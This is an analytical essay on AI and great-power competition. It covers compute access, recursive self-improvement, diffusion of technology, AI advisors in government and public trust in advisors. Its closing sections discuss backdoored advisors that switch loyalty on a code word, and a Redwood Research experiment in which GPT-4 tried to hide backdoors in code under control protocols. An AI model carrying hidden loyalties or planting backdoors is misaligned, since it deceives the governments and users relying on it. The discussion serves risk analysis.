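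Buying access only partly solves the problem for a country with few chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continues, prices may rise or providers may have to ration access. In a crisis, an American provider would probably serve the American government first. Building data centres at home doesn't guarantee independence, because about 70% of the national AI projects in the index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

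### Whether AI research could make a short lead permanent

A lead of four months would matter far more if AI systems took over AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this argument the "dominance doctrine". According to the doctrine, human researchers currently limit how quickly AI improves. Once AI systems can do most of the research, each improvement makes them better at producing the next. If chips or electricity become the new limit, AI may help there too, for example by designing faster chips. Any lead then keeps growing. The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences until it can disable its opponents with little harm to itself, and it stops their AI programmes.

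The argument depends on each improvement making the next one come sooner. The table shows three invented cases. In each, the first doubling takes four months and the rival follows the same path four months later. The numbers are the leader's task length as a multiple of the rival's.

| Months from now | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Each doubling takes 20% more time than the last |
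|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 2 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 2 | 30 | 1.5 |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, the leader's advantage grows from twofold to thirtyfold in 14 months, even though the rival is never more than four months behind. The advantage shrinks if the doublings take longer and longer. Automating research could lead to either outcome, because AI systems might speed up the work and still find each improvement harder than the last.

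Even in the accelerating case, the rival reaches the leader's month-18 level by month 22. The leader has to do something within those four months that stops the rival or puts it permanently behind. An AI system might design a new weapon in a week, but a factory has to build it and an army has to deploy it. Cyberattacks are quicker, so they are a more plausible way to use a short lead.

Supporters of the dominance doctrine also assume that the leader can control its own systems. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect similarly rapid progress but think that people would lose control of the systems. In that case, the country with the lead wouldn't win either.

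Compute could stop the acceleration, because AI researchers need it to test their ideas. If programming takes 40% of a research project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other 60%, an AI system that programs ten times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant programming would make it only about 1.7 times as fast. AI could speed up research more by choosing better experiments. Adding compute, however, is slow, because it requires new power plants and cooling systems that take years to build.

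So far there is little sign of a self-sustaining loop. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose about 12 points in the year to April 2026, from 147 for OpenAI's o3 to 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September implies a faster pace since then, but the margins of error on these scores are several points wide, so the apparent speedup could be due to chance. A loop running only inside the leading companies should also be quickly widening their lead over open-weight models, but that lead grew by only about one point between October 2025 and May 2026.

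Amadori and colleagues quote an old Anthropic pitch deck that forecast that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds. Those later rounds have hardly begun, but in June 2026 an open-weight model was already as good at short cyber tasks as Anthropic's best model from February.

None of this rules out a later loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement. Developers of open-weight models can also use AI in their research, so the gap between their models and closed ones would show only part of AI's effect. The fastest progress might also be happening in models that companies haven't released. Segal thinks that if AI systems can improve themselves rapidly, and frontier models still need enormous amounts of energy, compute and money, countries such as India and Japan may never catch up.

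### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, sort these uncertainties into three questions in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), first published in *Foreign Affairs*. They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability that can improve itself) or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI. Each question has two possible answers, which combine into eight possible worlds.

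| Progress and copying | China races | China doesn't race |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | An arms race in which a narrow lead could be decisive | The United States is alone at the frontier |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Dangerous AI spreads widely, and resilience matters most | The United States leads for a short time |
| Limited AI, hard to copy | A long race in both research and adoption | A comfortable American lead |
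| Limited AI, easy to copy | A race to get systems into use around the world | Much the same race, probably with open-source models dominant |

The view that the most capable advisor decides contests fits the first row best, and the view that cheap, widely used AI matters more fits the last row best. The case for either view depends mostly on which world its supporters expect, so it is incomplete unless they say which one.

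Open-weight models that catch up within months suggest that models are easy to copy, but the national shares of compute suggest that hardware is not. Sullivan and Feldman recognise this difference, but their table allows only one answer to whether copying is easy. A country could copy an advisor in four months and still be unable to run even a fifth as many copies as its rival. It would belong in the last row of the table for a single important decision and in the third row for work that needs thousands of copies.

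A lead can be valuable even when it is easy to copy. If superintelligence is possible, Sullivan and Feldman expect even a short period in second place to leave a country vulnerable, and they think reaching it first would matter even more if progress kept compounding. They also consider whether a leader should use a short lead to block others or to strengthen its own defences. If AI's capabilities are limited, the country in second place mostly loses some customers for a few months.

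The case for chip controls depends on why catching up is easy. If China can make its own competitive chips, the controls are essentially useless. If it catches up through theft or distillation, they still delay it somewhat. If AI is limited and copying is easy, the controls may even be harmful, since they could slow the spread of American systems without holding China back.

China's choice also depends on what the United States does. Sullivan and Feldman think that if the United States reached superintelligence while China wasn't racing, China would probably start racing overnight. An American plan that relies on a rival staying out of the race could therefore fail once the United States reaches superintelligence.

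They advise governments to plan for the world they think most likely and then protect themselves against the worst ones. Suppose staying at the frontier costs $100 billion more than following four months behind, and would prevent a $2 trillion loss if a narrow lead turned out to be decisive. If the extra spending has no other benefit, it is worthwhile when the chance that a narrow lead is decisive is above 5%. A government that thinks cheap AI will probably matter more can therefore still have good reason to pay for the best.

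Few governments have $100 billion for this. The cheapest protection for most is to keep copies of the best open-weight models and enough chips to run them, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. No foreign government can switch those copies off, but the copies don't improve. A model that was four months behind when a state downloaded it will be 16 months behind a year later. With a doubling time of four months, it will then handle tasks only a sixteenth as long as the leading model's.

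## What it takes to turn advice into power

A country with an old open-weight model can become stronger than a rival with a newer one if many more of its firms and offices use the model well. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, supports this idea with evidence from the industrial revolutions. He summarised his argument in *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, a March 2025 ECIPE podcast interview about his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

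### Why Ding thinks spread matters more than invention

Nearly every industry can use general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer. Ding argues that the lead goes to the country that spreads such a technology most widely through its own economy, wherever it was invented. This takes decades, and the gains appear in many industries. In the usual account, a country gains power by inventing something first and dominating the new industry that grows up around it, and the benefits come quickly and mostly from that industry.

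Electricity took about four decades to raise American productivity across the economy. Factories had run all their machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts. At first, owners used electric power to drive groups of machines. They began to use electricity intensively only after they had worked out how to power each machine separately and rearranged their factories accordingly. A ministry that gives every official a chatbot but still sends each memo through six layers of approval is at a similarly early stage.

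Ding thinks skill is one of the biggest bottlenecks. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a brewery or a railway, so the schools and courses that train them matter more than a few brilliant inventors. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he attributes Britain's early lead to the gradual spread of iron machinery rather than to cotton textiles. He argues that coal can't explain the lead because the Netherlands also had cheap coal by the time the machinery began to spread, whereas Britain had more people who understood applied mechanics.

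The rivalry between Germany and the United States from 1870 to 1913 is a closer parallel to today's competition over AI. Germany dominated chemicals, the most scientific industry of the period. It led the world in making and exporting synthetic dyes, and the best American students went there for their doctorates in chemistry. But American universities such as MIT led in turning the science into chemical engineering, a general training in processes such as crystallisation. The methods spread from dyes to oil, food preservation and many other industries. The United States overtook Britain in productivity, which Germany never did, and later used its productive economy to build military strength in two world wars.

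This case suggests that a country can be behind in the leading science and still become the strongest economy. It can't show how much of the American lead came from chemical engineering, since the United States also had far more land, more people and a larger home market than Germany. Ding has only three main cases (the third is competition between the United States and Japan in information technology), and he says his book doesn't fully explain even Britain's rise.

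Ding (2023) applied the theory to AI in testimony to a US Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. He argued that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it. He divided indicators from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on science and technology, into innovation and diffusion. China's average rank on innovation was 13.8, close to the American 11.9, but on diffusion it was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States. He also counted the universities that met a minimum standard for training AI engineers, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. He used the same count in 2025 to argue that the United States was very well placed to lead in adopting AI.

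The count is a weak measure of how many competent engineers universities train, because a university qualified if it employed one researcher who had published one paper at a leading AI conference. The data are also from 2020 and 2021, and other parts of the testimony are out of date. Ding quoted an article he had co-written, which said that China's language models trailed by years, not months. They now trail by months. That doesn't refute his theory, in which having the best model matters little, but Chinese adoption may have changed just as quickly.

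### Whether models are becoming a commodity

If every country can get roughly the same AI, a country can gain an advantage only through how it uses that AI. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an Asia Society essay, Graylin argues that the United States and China are already close to that point. He writes that the gap between their models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. By his account, the Chinese models released around Lunar New Year in 2026 were within a few percent of the leading American ones and cost about a tenth as much. He thinks the United States is spending heavily on a race for superintelligence while China puts "good enough" AI to work across its economy.

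The claimed price gap is plausible and may be too small, since MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro undercut Anthropic's Opus models by more. But these comparisons set cheap Chinese models against expensive American ones. American companies also sell cheap models, so low prices don't necessarily give China an advantage.

The performance claim is more doubtful. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by four months in early 2026, and Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models consistently scored behind American ones in evaluations over the last year. A gap of "a few percent" can also be larger than it sounds. The gap on Epoch AI's index was only about 5% of the leading score, but it equaled more than eight months of progress at OpenAI's pace. Kimi K3 did less than half as well as the leading American models on the Chrome flaws, so AI isn't a commodity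 for breaking into computers, though it may already be one for drafting reports.

Graylin's evidence about deployment mostly concerns the number of users. For example, ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has over 100 million daily users, and people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% of working-age Chinese. China still had about 150 million users to America's 58 million because its population is much larger. In Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa explains why China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many people assume. He distinguishes between races for the best models, for use at home and for use abroad, and a country could lead in one and trail in another.

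None of these numbers measure whether people have reorganised their work around AI. Ding gives the example of Chinese hospitals that announce, as a publicity stunt, that they have adopted DeepSeek. Many surveys would count such a hospital as an adopter, even if its doctors worked exactly as before.

### Long contests and short ones

Ding's theory concerns economic productivity, which builds up slowly. Suppose spreading AI more widely adds one percentage point a year to a country's growth, and the country's strength rises in proportion to its output. After 40 years, the country is 49% stronger than an otherwise equal rival, and the contest formula gives it an 88% chance of winning if decisiveness is 5. After two years, it is only 2% stronger, and its chance is 52%.

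An election campaign or a short war could therefore end before the gains from diffusion become large. Kokotajlo's claim that politics can move faster than growth is about contests like these. Ding himself told ECIPE that he doesn't expect AI to have a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts it first. If he is right, growth caused by AI won't decide a crisis in 2027.

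In his Senate testimony, Ding says the theory has less bearing on military power, prestige and control of supply chains, where it may be right to focus on who innovates first. But he adds that an army can be first to field an advanced system and still be slow to adopt it throughout its branches, and cites *Engines of Power* (2021), a paper he wrote with Allan Dafoe. A general with a superb AI advisor gains less if field units can't use its plans.

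In a short contest, though, the technology may not have to spread far. Training engineers for a whole economy takes decades, but a cabinet and its negotiators may be only fifty people. A government could give them all an AI advisor in a few weeks, if it had permission to use the system on secret material and the officials were willing to listen.

### Getting an advisor into a government

Suppose the first government's million-dollar advisor concludes that a rival is running out of foreign currency and will accept much worse trade terms in six weeks, so it recommends stalling. The advisor needs intelligence reports on the rival's central bank to reach this conclusion. The prime minister has to believe it, the negotiators have to stall convincingly, and the government's own exporters have to survive six weeks without a deal. If any of these steps fails, the excellent advice may be worth nothing.

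According to Graylin, an AI system may need over 12 months to get the accreditation that the American military requires for national security work, which delays its access to secrets. He cites reports that planners of recent military operations against Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 20 months old, because certification couldn't keep up with newer models. If the length of task that the best AI can do doubles every four months, a 20-month-old model can handle tasks only 1/32 as long as the newest can.

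A slow approval process can thus cancel a lead in research. If a rival waits four months for a comparable open-weight model and approves it in one, its officials are using the equivalent of a five-month-old model, while officials in the leading country may still be using one from a year ago. Graylin says Chinese agencies face far fewer testing delays, but he gives no figures. In the Iran example, though, if planners could manage with a 20-month-old model, the newest one wasn't essential to that job.

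Civilian agencies in the United States have also been slow to adopt AI. By early 2025, private-sector job advertisements were about four times as likely to relate to AI as public-sector ones, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. Civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many uses of AI in 2024 as in 2023, but the Department of Defense still accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. A trade ministry could therefore lack an AI advisor that the defence ministry has been using for years.

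Old computer systems, a shortage of technical staff and complicated purchasing rules make it harder for governments to use AI, as they did with earlier technologies. AI also needs organised data, and governments keep much of theirs on paper or in systems that can't exchange it. Officials also have a reason to avoid introducing new systems, because they may lose their jobs if a system fails and may get little reward if it works.

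Waiting for a crisis before adopting an AI advisor is risky, because an agency that has to install one in a month has little time to test it, and its staff may not know enough to question the supplier's claims. Hasty adoption is risky even without a crisis, because whoever controls the system might read sensitive data or quietly influence decisions. Governments can adopt advisors sooner without dropping the tests by hiring technical staff early and accepting another agency's approval of the same system.

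### When officials don't believe the plan

An advisor with full access can still fail to persuade the people who have to act. The economist Joshua Gans models this problem mathematically in *AI as Strategist* (2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. He starts from a definition of strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". In the trade dispute, the choice to stall is a strategy because it also guides the choices of the customs service, the central bank and the press office.

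Gans imagines an organisation that makes three decisions, each with its own manager. Each decision has one choice that is best on its own, but no one knows for certain which it is. The organisation also gains when the choices fit together. A strategist, who may be a person or an AI system, can study a decision and form a view. If the strategist has control, that view becomes the decision. Without control, the strategist can only announce a recommendation. The manager follows it with some probability, which Gans calls agreement, and otherwise uses his own judgment.

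If the strategist is right with probability s, the manager is right with probability m, and agreement is ρ, the chance of a right decision after an announcement is

ρs + (1 − ρ)m

The improvement over the manager's own judgment is ρ(s − m). A more accurate advisor therefore helps only to the extent that people follow its advice. The table shows how likely officials are to decide correctly if they would be right 60% of the time on their own.

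| How often the advisor is right | Officials follow 20% of its advice | Officials follow 50% | Officials follow 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 75% | 87% |
| 80% | 64% | 70% | 78% |
| 70% | 62% | 65% | 69% |

An advisor that is right 70% of the time and whose advice is nearly always followed does slightly better than one that is right 90% of the time but whose advice is hardly ever followed.

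In one of Gans's examples, an AI strategist is 90% confident in its view, the managers are 60% confident in theirs, and agreement is 80%. He calculates that the announcement is worth only 53% of what the strategist would achieve with control, because he also multiplies by the ratio of the managers' confidence to the strategist's. This seems too low, since a sound recommendation doesn't become less accurate when the person following it has doubts. By the formula above, control raises the chance of a right decision from 60% to 90%, and an announcement raises it to 84%, which is 80% of the gain if coordination plays no part. Doubt would do more damage if officials carried out the plan half-heartedly, but the model doesn't include that.

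A plan is more likely to fail when it depends on many offices. If each office cooperates with an independent probability of 80%, three offices all cooperate 51% of the time, and ten do so only 11% of the time. A brilliant plan that needs ten offices may therefore be less useful than a decent one that needs two. An advisor that understands the organisation would take this into account, so a more capable advisor may be part of the solution.

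A leader can also order officials to follow the plan. Gans shows that this control adds most when agreement is low, and he expects agreement to depend on the kind of decision. In his examples, managers reorganising a supply chain, where there is plenty of data, follow the AI 85% of the time and a human strategist 70%. When they consider entering a new market, they follow the AI only 40% of the time and the human 80%. Guessing when a foreign government will give in is much more like entering a new market, so an AI advisor might need the leader's authority most on such questions.

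Those percentages are invented, and Gans calls his picture of data-driven AI and intuitive humans a caricature. It may be wrong about trust, since people in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues rated chatbots as more trustworthy than human advisors. The model also assumes that officials reject good and bad advice equally often. But an experienced negotiator may notice a mistake that the AI missed, so an organisation that follows 100% of its advisor's recommendations isn't necessarily better off than one that follows 90%.

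Gans mentions that AI could increase agreement because an AI strategist can explain its reasoning to the heads of marketing, operations and research all at once, while a chief executive can't meet them all at the same time. In the trade dispute, the first government could ask its expensive advisor for the plan and have a cheap system in each office answer officials' questions about it. If that raised the average rate at which officials followed the advice from 50% to 80%, it would help as much in the model as raising the advisor's accuracy from 80% to 92%.

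Even with complete agreement, a government may lack the means to act. If the first government's exporters will go bankrupt after four weeks without a deal, it can't stall for six. A richer government could lend its exporters money and wait. Ding's theory therefore matters even in a short contest, because earlier decades of productivity growth determine how much a government can afford to do when the advice arrives.

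### Advisors that everyone can use

Carl Shulman, who studies how advanced AI could affect society, sees public trust as a way to get good advice acted on. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he imagined AI advisors that were far better than people at forecasting and policy. Anyone could use them and would have good reason to believe they were honest. An official could then follow their advice without taking all the blame if things went wrong.

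His main example is the COVID-19 pandemic. Local officials in Wuhan may have had reason to play down the first cases, since causing a panic could have hurt their careers. If everybody up to the national leadership had known what an honest advisor recommended, reporting the outbreak would have been safer for these officials. Later, politicians hesitated to spend enough on vaccines that might not work. If voters had known that the best available estimate favoured spending much more, a politician who refused would have looked worse when the vaccines arrived late.

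A leader's own advisor doesn't have to convince the public first. Shulman expects the leaders of countries such as the United States and China to have systems that their allies built, or at least audited. These systems could find where a policy was stuck, such as a committee holding up a vaccine trial.

People of different political views could check each other's systems. Suppose computer scientists on the left and right each train a model to predict events accurately, then examine its internal workings to find what it represents as true. If both models give the same answer, people on both sides have a reason to believe it, even if they can't follow the technical work. Shulman compares this to scientists of many religions agreeing on the age of the dinosaurs.

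Public advice of this kind gives no party an edge just by being available, since its opponents have it too. But it could make a country better governed than its rivals, and it could limit what a faction gains from secretly using a superb persuader. Shulman thinks the effect would be enormous if even 5% of voters took such advice seriously and switched parties because of it. If all of them moved from one party to the other, the margin would change by ten percentage points. The real effect would be smaller, because some of those voters would already support the party that the advice favoured.

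Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politics is about power as well as knowledge. For example, an opposition party might ask its AI advisor how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman replied that most people would consider this horrible, and that the tactic works mainly when voters blame the wrong party, a mistake that honest advisors could help them avoid. But he noted that people like news that flatters their own side, so they might choose AI systems that protect their beliefs. Cheap AI could also produce persuasive propaganda for views that hardly any expert would defend. His best guess is that AI will improve public understanding, but he expects it to make things either much better or much worse.

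Loyalty can also conflict with honesty. Shulman gives the example of a regime that trains its AI to make officials score highly on a loyalty test. Officials who use it might come to believe the regime's propaganda, and some of them would later run the country. A very capable advisor could then leave its government worse informed than a mediocre but honest advisor would.

### Advisors with hidden loyalties

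A system can seem honest in every test and still serve somebody else. Shulman points out that a person who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI has reason to doubt an answer that favours OpenAI. A more serious danger is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a special signal. An advisor might give excellent recommendations for years and then, after receiving a code word, start working for its manufacturer or a foreign government. Even a country's own president could use systems loyal to him to overthrow the legislature.

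Nobody can currently rule out hidden loyalties in an AI model reliably. Shulman notes that Russia and China can't find every weakness in Microsoft Windows, and that people have deliberately planted vulnerabilities in open-source software whose code anyone can read. A state that downloads an open-weight model keeps anyone else from switching it off, but still can't be sure the model has no hidden loyalties.

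A weaker advisor can therefore be the better choice. Suppose a foreign system would bring a government $100 million a year in better decisions, and a weaker one that it trusts completely would bring $70 million. If the foreign system were disloyal, it would cost the government $1 billion instead. The foreign system has the higher expected value only if the chance of disloyalty in a given year is below about 2.7%. At 5%, its expected value falls to $45 million. The government may be unable to tell whether the true chance is closer to 2.7% or 5%.

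Doubt also lowers the value of a loyal system. Ministers who distrust it will follow less of its advice and may withhold the intelligence reports it needs. In the table above, a distrusted advisor that is right 90% of the time but followed only 20% of the time does worse than a trusted one that is right 80% of the time and followed half the time.

Trust is harder to establish between rivals. A treaty on AI safety might be easier to reach if both sides believed the same advisor, but the country with the better model may not want to hand over its parameters for inspection, because they are a large part of its bargaining power. Each side could train its own advisor once the technology is mature and its methods are in textbooks, but that doesn't help a country that has to negotiate while it is still behind.

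Shulman suggests using the weaker, trusted model to cross-examine the stronger one. Following an argument is often easier than coming up with it, so a government could require the stronger system to show its evidence, answer questions consistently and state its predictions in advance. He cites an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in the programs it wrote. The researchers tested ways to get useful code from it without letting backdoors through, and these helped but weren't perfect.

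In the trade dispute, a trusted model could check the advisor's figures for the rival's currency reserves against the original reports and look for contradictions in the advisor's reasoning. It would have much more trouble judging whether the rival's leaders will give in after six weeks, or whether the advisor recommends waiting because a delay would help the company that made it.
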